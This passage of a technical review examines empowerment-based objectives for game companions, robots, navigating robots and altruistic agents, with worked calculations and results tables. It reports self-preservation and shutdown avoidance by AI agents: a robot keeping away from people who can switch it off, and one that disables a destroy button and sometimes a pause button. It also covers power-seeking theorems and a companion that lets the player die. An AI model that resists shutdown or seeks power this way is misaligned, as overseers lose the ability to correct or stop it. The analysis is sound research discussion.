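A simplified calculation reproduces both outcomes. Suppose the player and the companion have 3 bits each, the companion has 1 bit of transfer empowerment, and it can save either the player or itself. If the companion dies, its two terms fall to zero, so saving the player scores $0.5\times3=1.5$. If the player would otherwise die, saving itself scores $0.2\times3=0.6$. If the player would instead survive with a wound that halves their empowerment, saving itself scores $0.75+0.6+0.3=1.65$, slightly more than the 1.5 for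 saving the player.

If new abilities raise the companion's empowerment from 3 bits to 8, saving itself while the player dies scores 1.6, and the companion lets the player die, even though the weights are unchanged. The weights set an exchange rate, at which 2.5 bits of the companion's empowerment are worth one bit of the player's, rather than a ranking that always puts the player first. A more capable companion has more bits and so counts for more in the total. The building example has the same dependence on units, but here the assistant's own bits grow with every improvement.

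Guckelsberger and colleagues accept that their weights might not work in another game, and they suggest two alternatives. One is a strict order, in which the companion maximises the player's empowerment first, then transfer empowerment, then its own. The other is to evolve the weights over many runs of the game with an automated player. But evolution needs a score to select by, and that score would determine how much the player's options count.

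### From the dungeon to the Three Laws

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) applied the three terms, previously used in games, to robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, published in 1942, require a robot to protect humans from harm, to obey them unless that would cause harm, and to protect itself unless the first two laws forbid it. To follow these laws, a robot would have to understand words such as "harm". Salge and Polani look for quantities that produce similar behaviour without relying on language, which they present as a heuristic, not a complete ethics for robots.

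The human's empowerment stands in for the first law. In one simulation, a laser bars a person's way but doesn't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam by standing in it. The robot has no reason to do this until the person is close enough to walk past. The robot's own empowerment stands in for the third law, because a broken robot can't affect anything.

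For the second law, Salge and Polani reverse the direction of transfer empowerment, so that it runs from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. A robot can raise this value by staying where the person can affect it and by reacting to them consistently. In their simulation, the person has a lot of influence over a robot that copies their movements whenever it can see them. People could learn how the robot reacts and use gestures to direct it.

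This is responsiveness, not quite obedience. Mutual information depends on whether different human actions lead to different robot reactions, not on which reaction follows which action. A robot that always steps left when the person points right would score as well as one that steps right.

The reversal matters because control over something two agents share is, in their words, "a limited resource". The 2016 version credits the companion for its influence over the player, including its ability to block or shoot them, whereas the 2017 version credits the robot for the person's influence over it.

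The robot's own empowerment term still gives it a reason to avoid people. In another simulation, a safety mechanism switches the robot off when it comes within a set distance of a person. The robot's empowerment is zero within that distance and drops just outside it, because the person can step forward and stop the robot. Human-to-robot transfer empowerment is highest in that same outer area, for the same reason. A robot that maximised only its own empowerment would therefore keep away from anyone able to switch it off. Even without an off switch, an unpredictable person makes the results of the robot's actions less certain, which also lowers its empowerment.

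Salge and Polani include only one person in each simulation and give no rule for adding a second. In a short passage on "multi-agent empowerment", they write that they have not considered it in the true sense, but the problem they describe is technical. Their calculation fixes a whole sequence of actions in advance, so nobody in it can react to anybody else partway through. Heitzig and Potham likewise describe the 2017 paper as covering the single-human case. With two people, the designer would need to weight the two people's empowerment against each other and decide whose actions the robot should respond to when they conflict.

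### Should the machine's own empowerment count?

The practical case for including the companion's own empowerment is that the companion plans only two actions ahead. Within that horizon, its death reduces the player's empowerment little or not at all, although it leaves the player to face every later enemy alone. Giving weight to the companion's own empowerment compensates for this short horizon. Salge and Polani use this argument to defend the companion that lets the player take a minor wound, since the player may well prefer losing a health point to losing a helper.

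Salge and Polani also illustrate the point with a thought experiment in which a robot must either scratch one person or allow the destruction of all the peaceful robots on Earth. A strict reading of Asimov's laws requires it to avoid the scratch. But without robots, many people would later lack help and protection, so over a long enough period the scratch would harm humans less than losing the robots. Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot that maximised human empowerment over a long horizon would also preserve itself and respond to people, and that the other two terms are short-term proxies for long-term human empowerment.

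If they are right, the machine's empowerment has no value of its own and belongs in the formula only because the horizon is short. A constant weight on it would then be wrong in most situations, because the machine's survival matters a great deal to a person when it is the only rescuer, and hardly at all when ten other rescuers are waiting.

Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper gives some theoretical support for the conjecture. Their objective contains only human power, yet they expect a system that pursues it to protect its own existence. They analyse a model with one human, a pause button and a destroy button, in which the human is more powerful while the robot is running. For most parameter values, the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects the human to press the buttons too often, or a pause would reduce the human's power too much. Leaving out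 a term for the machine's own power therefore does not remove self-preservation, but ties it to the machine's usefulness, whereas including one rewards the machine for power that helps nobody.

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) used the same formula in a second game but made the player's weight negative, with 0.5 for the NPC, −0.5 for the player and 0.1 for transfer empowerment. On a platform surrounded by lava, the NPC pushed the player in and blocked the way back. An NPC that could also heal gave the player enough health to survive but not enough to get back to the platform, since a living player it could control added to its own empowerment. With a lower weight on its own empowerment, the NPC let the player die. A friendly companion's objective still includes this incentive to control the player, and the player's positive weight has to outweigh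 it.

### Why nothing fixes the weights

The strict order that Guckelsberger and colleagues suggested in 2016 avoids choosing weights, but Salge and Polani explain that it fails because some action nearly always raises human empowerment by a tiny amount, so the robot would never consider the second or third term. Leximin has the same problem when the values are estimated. A weighted sum lets every term count, but Salge and Polani find no trade-off that isn't arbitrary, though their conjecture about long horizons comes closest. That conjecture would be hard to test as they state it, because the computation needed to calculate empowerment rises steeply with the horizon. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes an attempt to reduce this computation by searching only part of the tree of possible futures.

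The choice of sensors makes the weights even harder to interpret. If the human and the robot could both perceive everything, human empowerment and human-to-robot transfer empowerment would be the same quantity, and the formula would count it twice. Salge and Polani keep them apart by letting each agent perceive only its own position. They expect one bit of human empowerment to be worth more than one bit of the transfer kind, but don't say how much more. For the 2018 game, Guckelsberger and colleagues called the weights a feature for creating different characters. An NPC with a ranged attack waits for the player to enter its territory if it gives its own empowerment moderate weight, but chases the player at its own risk if that weight is very low. This is reasonable for a game designer who wants variety, but it doesn't help decide how much a real person's options should count.

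### Later tests

The evidence from 2016 consists of a few scenarios that Guckelsberger and colleagues designed themselves, with no human players and no comparison with other companions. *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, a master's thesis at Aalto University that Guckelsberger advised, reports a much larger test. In 39,240 runs on 120 maps under varying rules, a planning program played alongside NPCs with three different settings of the weights. With the hostile setting, the player scored fewer points than with an NPC that acted at random, but supportive behaviour "did not emerge". The thesis covers only one test game and an artificial player, but it is the most systematic test of the method, and it counts against the claim that the formula yields a helpful companion in general. One possible reason is that having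 more options does not necessarily earn the player more points.

Later work has mostly used the formula's terms separately. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) uses transfer empowerment as an incentive for artificial agents to coordinate. The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* maximises the human's effective empowerment, with no term for its own.

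Polani has since studied self-interest and altruism as separate policies in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026). The paper simulates two pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic tendon, each driven by its own agent. When both agents maximised their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one swung upright, stayed there and held the weaker one down. When one agent maximised the other's empowerment, the other could stand upright with less strength than it otherwise needed. In a simulated flock of 100 agents, 99 maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader gained empowerment and moved against the rest of the flock, while the others lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction.

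## Robots that add up the empowerment of the agents around them

In the flock that Shah and colleagues simulated, many agents served one. A robot crossing a busy hall, by contrast, is one machine among several people and can get in the way of all of them. Researchers have combined the empowerment of everyone around such a robot into a single number, sometimes to train the robot and sometimes to evaluate it. They have also trained teams of robots on a measure of what the whole team can influence.

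### A robot that lets people pass

In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among five moving pedestrians. Its reward combines a task reward with an estimate $\hat I$ of the pedestrians' empowerment:

$$R=(1-\beta)\,\hat I+\beta\,R_{\text{task}},\qquad \beta=0.25.$$

The task reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision, with a smaller penalty for coming within 20 centimetres of someone. It contains no rules about overtaking or giving way, so any such behaviour has to come from the empowerment term. The formula gives empowerment three times the weight of the task, although the update rule later in the paper simply adds the two.

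Three neural networks produce the estimate. Each pedestrian has a map, a grid centred on them that records where their neighbours are and how they are moving. One network predicts a movement $u$ from the current maps $z$ alone. Another predicts the same movement from the maps before and after it, and a third predicts the next maps $z'$. The average of $\ln q(u\mid z',z)-\ln\omega(u\mid z)$ measures how much the next maps improve the prediction of the movement, and it is a lower bound on the mutual information between the movement and the next maps. If a robot stands in somebody's way, several different movements leave that person in much the same place, so the next maps improve the prediction less and the robot's reward falls.

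The reward has no separate term for each pedestrian, so it has no explicit weights. Van der Heiden and colleagues join all the maps into one long vector and compute a single mutual information for it. They describe the movement as a two-dimensional vector and don't explain how five people's movements fit into it, so the exact rule is somewhat unclear. When people are too far apart to affect each other, a measure of this kind should equal the equally weighted sum of their individual empowerment, because information about independent events adds up. It can differ from that sum when people are close together.

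All the simulated pedestrians follow ORCA, a hand-written rule under which each agent does its share of avoiding the others. The comparison includes a robot that also follows ORCA and three robots trained by reinforcement learning without empowerment, called CADRL, LSTM-RL and SARL. In a control, the pedestrians cannot see the robot, so they do not avoid it. The rates come from 500 test runs, and "too close" means within 10 centimetres of a pedestrian.

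| Robot | Success | Collisions | Too close | Robot's travel time | Pedestrians' travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 99% | 0% | 0% | 12.3 s | not reported |
| CADRL | 94% | 3.5% | 10% | 10.8 s | not reported |
| LSTM-RL | 98% | 2.2% | 5% | 11.3 s | not reported |
| SARL | 99% | 0.2% | 3% | 10.6 s | 10.7 s |
| Trained on empowerment | 99% | 0.1% | 3% | 10.9 s | 9.1 s |
| Invisible to pedestrians | not reported | not reported | not reported | 11.5 s | 9.1 s |

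The robot trained on empowerment is no better than SARL on the usual measures. Their collision rates differ by the equivalent of half a collision over 500 runs. But pedestrians took 10.7 seconds on average to reach their goals around SARL and only 9.1 around the empowerment robot, which is as fast as they walked when they could not see a robot. Having learned that people would avoid it, SARL reached its own goal 0.3 seconds sooner but delayed each of the five people by 1.6 seconds on average.

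In one pair of runs, SARL overtook two pedestrians, made a third change course and arrived after 9.2 seconds, when only two of the five people had arrived. The empowerment robot waited to let people by and arrived after 10.5 seconds, by which time all five had reached their destinations. It also moved more smoothly, probably because erratic movement makes the results of a pedestrian's steps harder to predict.

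Thirty people then each steered one pedestrian in an interactive simulator and rated the robot's social behaviour from 1 to 10. The empowerment robot scored higher than SARL and the invisible control, and the ratings of the three differed significantly (p < 0.01). This is decent evidence that empowerment can replace hand-written etiquette in a small simulated crowd. The evidence is weaker on how the robot treats each person, because the travel times are averages over the five and might have been just as good if the robot had held up one person and cleared the way for the other four.

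### Empowerment as a score for other robots

*In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) uses empowerment only as a measure. The paper suggests that designers could also use empowerment as an objective but leaves that to future work. It estimates each pedestrian's empowerment at every time step, averages it over that person's walk, then averages the results over all the pedestrians. Everyone therefore has equal weight, and for a fixed number of people the score puts robots in the same order as a sum would.

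They use the same three kinds of network as van der Heiden and colleagues, but train the first to imitate the pedestrians' recorded movements. Their formula instead includes the maximum over possible behaviour. Training by imitation makes the score closer to effective empowerment, so it depends partly on how these pedestrians walk.

In the test, people and a robot start on a circle and cross to the opposite side. Empowerment falls as everybody converges on the centre and recovers afterwards, and it is lower in larger crowds. Baddam and colleagues compared four robots over 500 trials each, and the scores differed overall by far more than chance would explain. The robot trained with SAC (a standard reinforcement learning method) and the robot that moved in a straight line at constant speed each differed significantly from every other robot.

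Success rates were 99% for SAC, 45.6% for ORCA, 44% for SARL and 5% for the straight-line robot. The paper gives no separate collision rates. In 2020, ORCA and SARL had both succeeded 99% of the time in a version of the same simulator. Baddam and colleagues had modified the simulator and removed ORCA's safety margin, so the two sets of figures are hardly comparable.

They include failed trials in the empowerment score and point out that a robot with a low success rate can still score well. A collision ends the trial, and the average covers only the time before it. If a person is comfortable for three seconds and then the robot hits them, only those three seconds count. This does little harm when the success rate is reported with the score, but a robot trained on the score alone would have hardly any reason to avoid collisions.

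Averaging over time also hides short, severe restrictions. A person who has 3 bits of empowerment for three quarters of their walk and none for the rest, because they are pinned against a wall, averages 2.25 bits, the same as someone who is mildly crowded throughout. But the score does register a gradual loss of freedom. In a single trial with ORCA, Baddam and colleagues compared it with a standard discomfort measure, which stayed at zero until people were very close and then jumped.

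Because the maps record only neighbours, a person with nobody nearby has an empty map whichever way they walk, so their empowerment is zero by definition. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), found this effect in agents on a grid that sensed only how many others were around them. The agents' empowerment was highest at a middle density and low in both sparse and packed crowds. Baddam and colleagues report only the decline as crowds get denser, perhaps because their pedestrians always had others nearby. In principle, a robot that maximised this measure could raise a solitary pedestrian's score by walking beside them, which few people would regard as giving the pedestrian more freedom.

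Neither navigation paper both trains a robot on empowerment and reports how much empowerment each pedestrian had. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) lists a later method that maximises the entropy of pedestrians' actions instead of empowerment. Entropy alone measures how varied people's movements are, regardless of whether the variety affects where they end up.

### Robot teams with one reward

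Later in 2020, van der Heiden and van Hoof worked with Efstratios Gavves and Christoph Salge on robots that have to cooperate with each other. Robots that train together can learn to rely on what their partners usually do and stop reacting to what they actually do. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, the four researchers add an empowerment term $\mathcal{E}$ to the reward $r$ that the team shares, so that each robot learns from $r+\mathcal{E}$. In one version, $\mathcal{E}$ is transfer empowerment, here the influence that one robot's action can have on another's next action. In the other it is

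$$\mathcal{E}^{J}(s_t)=\max_{\omega} I(\mathbf{a}_t;\,s_{t+1}\mid s_t),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the list of all the robots' actions, $s_t$ is the state of the whole environment and $\omega$ is a joint policy for choosing the actions. This is the capacity of the team as a whole, as if it were one organism with many limbs. The researchers chose it partly for cost, because transfer empowerment needs a calculation for every pair of robots. They call it "joint empowerment", but that name also serves for the equal-weight sum of separate agents' empowerment, which is a different quantity. *Joint capacity* is a clearer name for the measure here.

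They tested joint capacity on two kinds of task. In one, three agents have to cover three landmarks without being told who should go where. In the other, three simulated cars share a road with junctions or obstacles. They compared the results with those of MADDPG, a standard method for training several agents together.

| Task | Measure | MADDPG | With joint capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | Success | 80.5% | 95.9% |
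| Landmarks | Collisions | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| Road with junctions | Collisions | 12.7% | 5.6% |
| Road with junctions | Off the road | 11.8% | 6.6% |
| Road with obstacles | Collisions | 31.9% | 12.4% |
| Road with obstacles | Obstacles hit | 29.3% | 15.9% |

Joint capacity is low when agents are jammed together, because many combinations of actions then have the same result. So the extra term rewards the team for leaving room to manoeuvre. In one run of the landmark task, an agent passed up the nearest landmark for one further from its partner. The cars slowed earlier and gave way to others that were merging.

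Transfer empowerment helped less on the landmarks (89.9% success and 43.3% collisions). Its main test was a task where one agent sends symbols to guide another. With three landmarks and three symbols, it made little difference: the listener reached the target 91.1% of the time, compared with 92.0% for MADDPG. With six landmarks, only five symbols and obstacles the listener could not see, it raised the listener's success rate from 40.5% to 61.1%.

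These improvements are large, but the experiments don't quite test the problem that motivated the work. The researchers say they have not explored cooperation with unfamiliar partners, including humans. The tables also report averages for the team, which would not show whether one car had given way every time.

### Two people at a doorway

Joint capacity comes from the study of communication channels with several senders. In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv treat a shared environment as such a channel, because all the agents' actions affect the same next state of the world and can interfere with each other.

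Suppose Ada and Ben stand on opposite sides of a doorway wide enough for one person. Each can step forward or wait. If one steps and the other waits, the one who steps gets through. If both step, they bump into each other and stay where they are. Their choices can combine in four ways, but there are only three possible outcomes: Ada has crossed, Ben has crossed, or nobody has.

If Ada and Ben each had a doorway, they would have four possible outcomes, or 2 bits. With one doorway, if each independently steps half the time, nobody crosses in half of the encounters and each person crosses in a quarter of them. The entropy of the outcome is then 1.5 bits. This is the most they can achieve by choosing independently, which Capdepuy and colleagues call the *total capacity*. If Ada and Ben coordinate, they can make all three outcomes equally likely and reach the joint capacity, $\log_2 3\approx1.58$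 bits. The example relabels a channel that Capdepuy and colleagues analyse, and the figures are theirs.

#### Who gets the bits

The total can be divided in different ways. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the amounts of information that Ada and Ben can each send through the doorway per encounter, averaged over many encounters, then without coordination the limits are

$$R_A\le 1,\qquad R_B\le 1,\qquad R_A+R_B\le 1.5.$$

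Ada can have her full bit of empowerment while Ben has half a bit, or they can have 0.75 bits each. Both options total 1.5 bits, so the sum gives an assistant no reason to prefer the even split.

A more extreme case is a staircase light with a switch at each end, one used by Ada and the other by Ben. The light is either on or off, so the joint capacity is 1 bit however Ben behaves. If Ben never touches his switch, Ada controls the light completely and Ben's switching carries no information. If Ben flips his switch at random, Ada has no control over the light, even though the two together still determine whether it is on.

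An assistant that can change the building could make the division much worse. Suppose it could hold Ben behind a gate and open two extra rooms to Ada. She could then be in her own room, across the doorway or in either new room, which gives her four outcomes, or 2 bits. Ben would have 0 bits. The joint capacity would rise from 1.58 bits to 2, so an assistant that maximised joint capacity would close the gate.

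#### What each person perceives

Capdepuy and colleagues assume that both agents perceive the whole outcome. Under that assumption, Ada has 1 bit of empowerment even if Ben always steps forward, because she decides whether he gets through. If only her own position counts as her outcome, she has 0 bits, because she never leaves her room.

In a related result from the 2007 experiments, two agents on a small grid gained empowerment from being able to block each other, but only if each could sense something about where the other was. These measures count the power to obstruct others as a form of influence, so a designer who wants to protect people's freedom of movement would probably do better to count each person's influence over their own position.

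Shah and colleagues (2026) use a measure of that kind. Each agent has its own sensor, and the other agents' actions count as noise that reduces its control over what it senses. A program repeatedly finds each agent's best range of actions given the other agents' ranges, until no agent can gain by changing its own.

#### What coordination adds

At the doorway, coordination raises the pair's capacity by less than 6%. In a numerical search through small channels with two agents, Capdepuy and colleagues found none in which coordination more than doubled the pair's capacity. They also studied two agents on a line of tiles. Each agent can step left, step right or stay, but the two cannot share a tile. Coordination raised their capacity from 2.5 to 2.58 bits when they stood next to each other and from about 2.92 to 3 bits with one empty tile between them. With two empty tiles, coordination added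 nothing because they could no longer collide.

The gain disappears if we exclude the information in the signal that the agents use to coordinate. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that a shared signal cannot increase the amount of information the pair sends in addition to the signal itself.

Coordination benefits the individuals more. Suppose each person's outcome is again their own position, and Ben steps forward at random half the time. Ada's attempts to cross then fail half the time, and her empowerment is about 0.32 bits. If they take turns instead, each has 1 bit on their own turns and none on the other's, an average of 0.5 bits. Capdepuy and colleagues find a similar benefit in a channel where the agents interfere strongly. Taking turns lets each agent send at its maximum rate without interference, and allows divisions between the agents that they cannot reach without coordination.

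All these results concern two agents, a single time step and an environment without memory. Capdepuy and colleagues say it isn't clear how far the results extend.

### When the agents want different things

The robots in the cooperative tasks share one reward. A car that brakes to let another merge loses nothing, because the merging car's progress counts equally for both. The pedestrians in the crowd simulations have separate but compatible goals, since everyone can reach the far side of the circle if they take a few seconds to avoid each other. Success in these tasks provides good evidence that a joint objective can prevent jams and collisions, but very little evidence about what happens when one person can succeed only if another fails.

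In Shah and colleagues' experiment with two linked pendulums, each agent maximised only its own empowerment. When the two were about equally strong, both could swing upright together instead of one holding the other down, though each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent did. Cooperation between self-interested agents may therefore depend on neither being able to overpower the other. In a flock of 125 agents that each maximised their own empowerment, the agents split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Their average empowerment stayed well above that of an ordinary flock, whose members all end up flying the same way, so a high average is possible without agreement about where to go.

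Joint capacity can also count power that people have only if they agree. For example, suppose a safe has 100 drawers and two keypads. Ada and Ben each enter a number, and a drawer opens only if both enter its number, so nothing opens if they want different drawers and neither gives in. Together they can bring about 101 outcomes, including the one where every drawer stays shut, so their joint capacity is about 6.66 bits. But whatever number Ben enters, Ada can only open that drawer or leave it closed, which gives her at most 1 bit, and the same is true of Ben.

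Suppose an assistant must choose between this safe and two private cabinets, one for each person, with eight drawers each that open one at a time. The cabinets give Ada and Ben 3 bits each and a joint capacity of 6 bits, which is less than the safe's, so an assistant that maximised joint capacity would install the safe. That might be the better choice for a team with a single goal. But if Ada and Ben disagree, each would lose eight drawers they could open alone and get a hundred that they could open only with the other's cooperation. The equal-weight sum, which *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tests on a user and a bystander, is 6 bits for the cabinets and at most 2 for the safe, so an assistant that maximised it would choose the cabinets.

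## Altruistic agents that widen another agent's choices without a reward

Van der Heiden and colleagues trained their robots with a task reward as well as the empowerment term. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) removes the task reward. Its helper, the *altruistic agent*, has no task of its own and doesn't know the other agent's goal. It learns only to increase the other agent's *choice*, meaning the number or variety of future states that agent can reach. Examples include opening a door for the other agent and protecting it from interference.

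The agent that receives the help is the *leader*. It first learns a task by ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers then freeze its policy, put the altruistic agent into the same environment, and train that agent to maximise

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, C_L(s_t),$$

where $C_L(s_t)$ is the leader's choice in the current state. So the altruistic agent does receive a number to maximise, but the number contains no information from outside about whether the leader is succeeding.

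### Three ways to count choice

Let $S_{t+n}$ be the state the leader is in after $n$ steps if it follows its policy $\pi_L$. *Discrete choice* is the number of values this state can take with positive probability:

$$DC^n_L(s_t)=\big|\text{range}(S_{t+n}\mid s_t)\big|.$$

*Entropic choice* is the uncertainty about the same state, in bits:

$$EC^n_L(s_t)=H(S_{t+n}\mid s_t).$$

*Immediate choice* looks one step ahead and replaces the leader's states with its actions:

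$$IC_L(s_t)=H\big(\pi_L(a\mid s_t)\big).$$

For a small example, put a leader in the corner of an empty room of three by three cells. At each step it picks at random among five actions (up, down, left, right, stay), and if it walks into a wall it stays where it is. Two steps give 25 equally likely pairs of actions. Eleven of them leave the leader in the corner, five lead to each of the two neighbouring cells, two lead to the centre, and one leads to each of the cells two steps along the walls. The leader can therefore be in six different cells, so its discrete choice is 6. Its entropic choice is

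$$EC=\log_2 25-\frac{11\log_2 11+2\cdot 5\log_2 5+2\log_2 2}{25}\approx 2.11\text{ bits}.$$

Starting in the centre, it can reach all nine cells.

| Measure | Corner | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice, two steps | 6 | 9 |
| The same in bits | 2.58 | 3.17 |
| Entropic choice, two steps | 2.11 bits | 3.10 bits |
| Immediate choice | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Immediate choice if the leader never walks into walls | 1.58 bits | 2.32 bits |

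Entropic choice never exceeds the logarithm of discrete choice, and equals it only when every reachable state is equally likely. Discrete choice ignores how likely each state is, so a cell that the leader reaches once in 25 tries adds as much as one it reaches 11 times in 25. Like Du and colleagues' count of end states, discrete choice doesn't work in a continuous world. A program can estimate entropic choice from sampled futures, but it needs a model of where the leader will go, and the computation required grows with the horizon.

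Immediate choice needs by far the least computation because it uses only the leader's action probabilities, but it assumes that no two actions lead to the same state. This assumption fails in the corner, where three of the five actions leave the leader in place but immediate choice still counts all five. The measure gives sensible values if the leader has learned not to walk into walls.

A less obvious problem with using the leader's own policy is that it gives an agent that maximises immediate choice some reason to keep the leader undecided. Suppose a leader in the centre of the room has seen its goal on the right and steps that way with probability 0.96, leaving 0.01 for each other action. It has the same five options as before, but its immediate choice drops from 2.32 bits to 0.32. Discrete choice doesn't have this problem as long as the leader gives every action some probability.

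### Choice includes noise

The difference between choice and empowerment is easiest to see in entropic choice, which splits into two parts:

$$H(S_{t+n}\mid s_t)=I(A_L;S_{t+n}\mid s_t)+H(S_{t+n}\mid A_L,s_t).$$

Here $A_L$ is the leader's sequence of actions. The first term is the leader's effective empowerment. The second is the uncertainty about the future state that remains once the leader's actions are known. If the same actions always have the same results, the second term is zero and the two measures are equal. In the hall with eight doors, a person who ends up in a random room whichever door they take has 0 bits of empowerment but 3 bits of entropic choice.

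If the environment's state includes both agents' positions, an altruistic agent could raise the entropy of that state by moving at random, without helping the leader. Franzmeyer and colleagues prevent this by conditioning entropic choice on the altruistic agent's own actions, as $H(S_{t+n}\mid A_A,\pi_L,s_t)$, so the agent isn't rewarded for variety that comes only from varying its own actions.

### Why more choice should help with most goals

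The reason to expect this to help a leader whose goal is unknown comes from work on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals share some intermediate goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, prove that keeping options open is usually better for an agent that plans perfectly. Franzmeyer and colleagues reason that if most goals would lead an agent to seek options for itself, then giving it options should help with most goals.

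Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to a single room or right to either of two rooms, and the three rooms hold rewards of 5, 2 and 1 in some order. The 5 is on the right in four of the six possible orders, so going right is best in those four. More generally, whenever going left is strictly better, swapping the reward on the left with the reward in one particular room on the right makes going right strictly better. At least as many arrangements therefore favour the right as the left, whatever the three rewards are.

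In the theorem, "most" refers to a share of all the goals one can produce by permuting which states receive which rewards in a reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that this share can be well above half, and proves a bound of three-quarters in a small example where the earlier bound was only one half. At the fork, with $k$ rooms on the right, one on the left and no tied rewards, the share is $k/(k+1)$.

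The general theorem requires more than a larger number of options. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates it, a state has at least as much power as another, for most reward functions, if the futures available from the first contain a copy of those available from the second. Often neither set contains a copy of the other. For example, an assistant could let a person into a wing with three rooms, each one step away, or a wing with four rooms, each five steps away. If exactly one of the seven rooms holds a prize, the larger wing is better in four of the seven cases. But if every room holds a prize worth between £1 and £2 and the person discounts the future by half at each step, a prize in the larger wing is worth a sixteenth of what it would be worth in the smaller one, so the smaller wing is always better. No ranking of the two wings therefore holds for most versions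 of every goal, but discrete choice with a horizon of five steps still ranks the four-room wing above the three-room wing.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that no measure of power that qualifies as a convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face. The paper also objects that the theorems of Turner and colleagues assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of the rewards it receives at each moment. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that theorems of this kind don't establish a strong claim of convergence. An altruistic agent therefore has good theoretical support for opening a door that leaves every existing route intact, because the leader can still do everything it could do before. There is much less support for replacing the leader's options with a larger but different set.

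The theorem also shares a weakness with the reward bound of Myers and colleagues. It treats every assignment of rewards to states alike, but people's goals are far from evenly spread across those assignments.

### The door and the dead end

Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested the idea in two small gridworlds where a leader looks for an apple. In one, a door separates the leader from the apple and opens only while someone stands on a switch, which only the altruistic agent can work. In the other, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a dead end, so the altruistic agent only has to keep out of the leader's way.

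The experiments used horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. With long horizons and the higher discount factor, the altruistic agent held the door open in the first test and moved well clear of the path in the second. With short horizons and the lower discount factor, it didn't learn to open the door. With short horizons and the higher discount factor, it stood at the entrance to the dead end and blocked the leader from entering. Discrete and entropic choice led to the same behaviour.

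Extending the three-by-three room with a three-cell corridor reproduces the mistake. The corridor leads off the middle of one side, and the leader's goal is in its last cell. The altruistic agent can block the corridor by standing in its first cell, or wait out of the way. The table gives the leader's discrete choice.

| Horizon | Leader in centre, corridor open | Leader in centre, corridor blocked | Leader at its goal |
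|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 steps | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| 12 steps | 12 | 9 | 12 |

With a horizon of one step, blocking the corridor doesn't reduce the leader's options at first, and it keeps the leader out of a place where it has only two. With three steps, blocking immediately puts two cells out of the leader's reach but prevents a later drop from 9 reachable cells to 4. If the leader walks straight to its goal whenever it can and the discount factor is 0.9, an agent that blocks gets a total of 90, and one that stands aside gets about 61. With twelve steps, the leader can walk out of the dead end and reach every cell again, so going in doesn't reduce its options and the altruistic agent has no reason to stop it.

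A long horizon therefore solves the problem only because the leader can come back after reaching its goal. If reaching the goal were irreversible, like signing a contract, the leader's choice would stay low afterwards, however long the horizon. The theorem about options doesn't cover this case because it compares positions from which an agent has yet to pursue its goal, but the altruistic agent collects its reward at every step, including those after the leader has reached its goal.

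For comparison, Franzmeyer and colleagues ran the empowerment method of Du and colleagues in the same two gridworlds. The agent using it opened the door at a horizon of 3 but not at 1 or 12, and it left the dead end clear at a horizon of 1 but blocked it at 3 and 12. None of these horizons worked in both tests, whereas the choice measures had settings that did. Two hand-built grids are limited evidence for preferring one measure to the other, but they show how much such results can depend on the horizon.

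### Picking apples together

The second environment was level-based foraging, a standard test of cooperation in which two agents move around a grid and collect apples. To pick an apple, both must stand beside it at the same time, on different sides. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained two agents with a shared reward for apples. They then fixed the policy of one agent, the leader, and gave it a new partner, which received no reward for apples and was trained only to widen the leader's choices. They scored this partner by how many apples the leader collected.

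This experiment used immediate choice because estimating the leader's state many steps ahead would have taken a lot of computation. It compared the altruistic agent with a partner trained on the apple reward itself, one that acted at random, and one trained to visit as wide a variety of states as possible. The last comparison tests whether general exploration would have been enough.

They also calculated the altruistic agent's reward directly from the leader's policy instead of having the agent estimate it. This was a reasonable way to test the objective separately from the estimator, but it makes the claim "without knowing the goal" weaker than it sounds. The leader's policy came from training on apples, so when its action probabilities change as a partner approaches, the altruistic agent's reward includes information about apples. An assistant for a person would not have access to the person's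 policy and would have to infer the probabilities from what the person did.

### Guarding a leader from its pursuers

The third environment was a game of tag in a continuous space. Adversaries earned a reward for catching the leader, and the leader lost reward when they caught it or it left the playing area. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained both sides without altruistic agents, froze their policies, and then added a team of altruistic agents that learned from the leader's immediate choice and a small penalty for leaving the area. The score was the number of times the adversaries caught the leader in an episode.

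Immediate choice suits this game fairly well. A leader with an adversary close behind has only one sensible direction to run, so its policy has low entropy. When nobody is near, many directions are about equally good and the entropy rises. The altruistic agents could therefore get a higher reward by keeping the adversaries away, and they learned to protect the leader.

The altruistic team did better than the baselines with no helpers, helpers that moved at random, helpers that learned only from the boundary penalty, and even helpers trained on the leader's own reward.

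### Beating the leader's own reward

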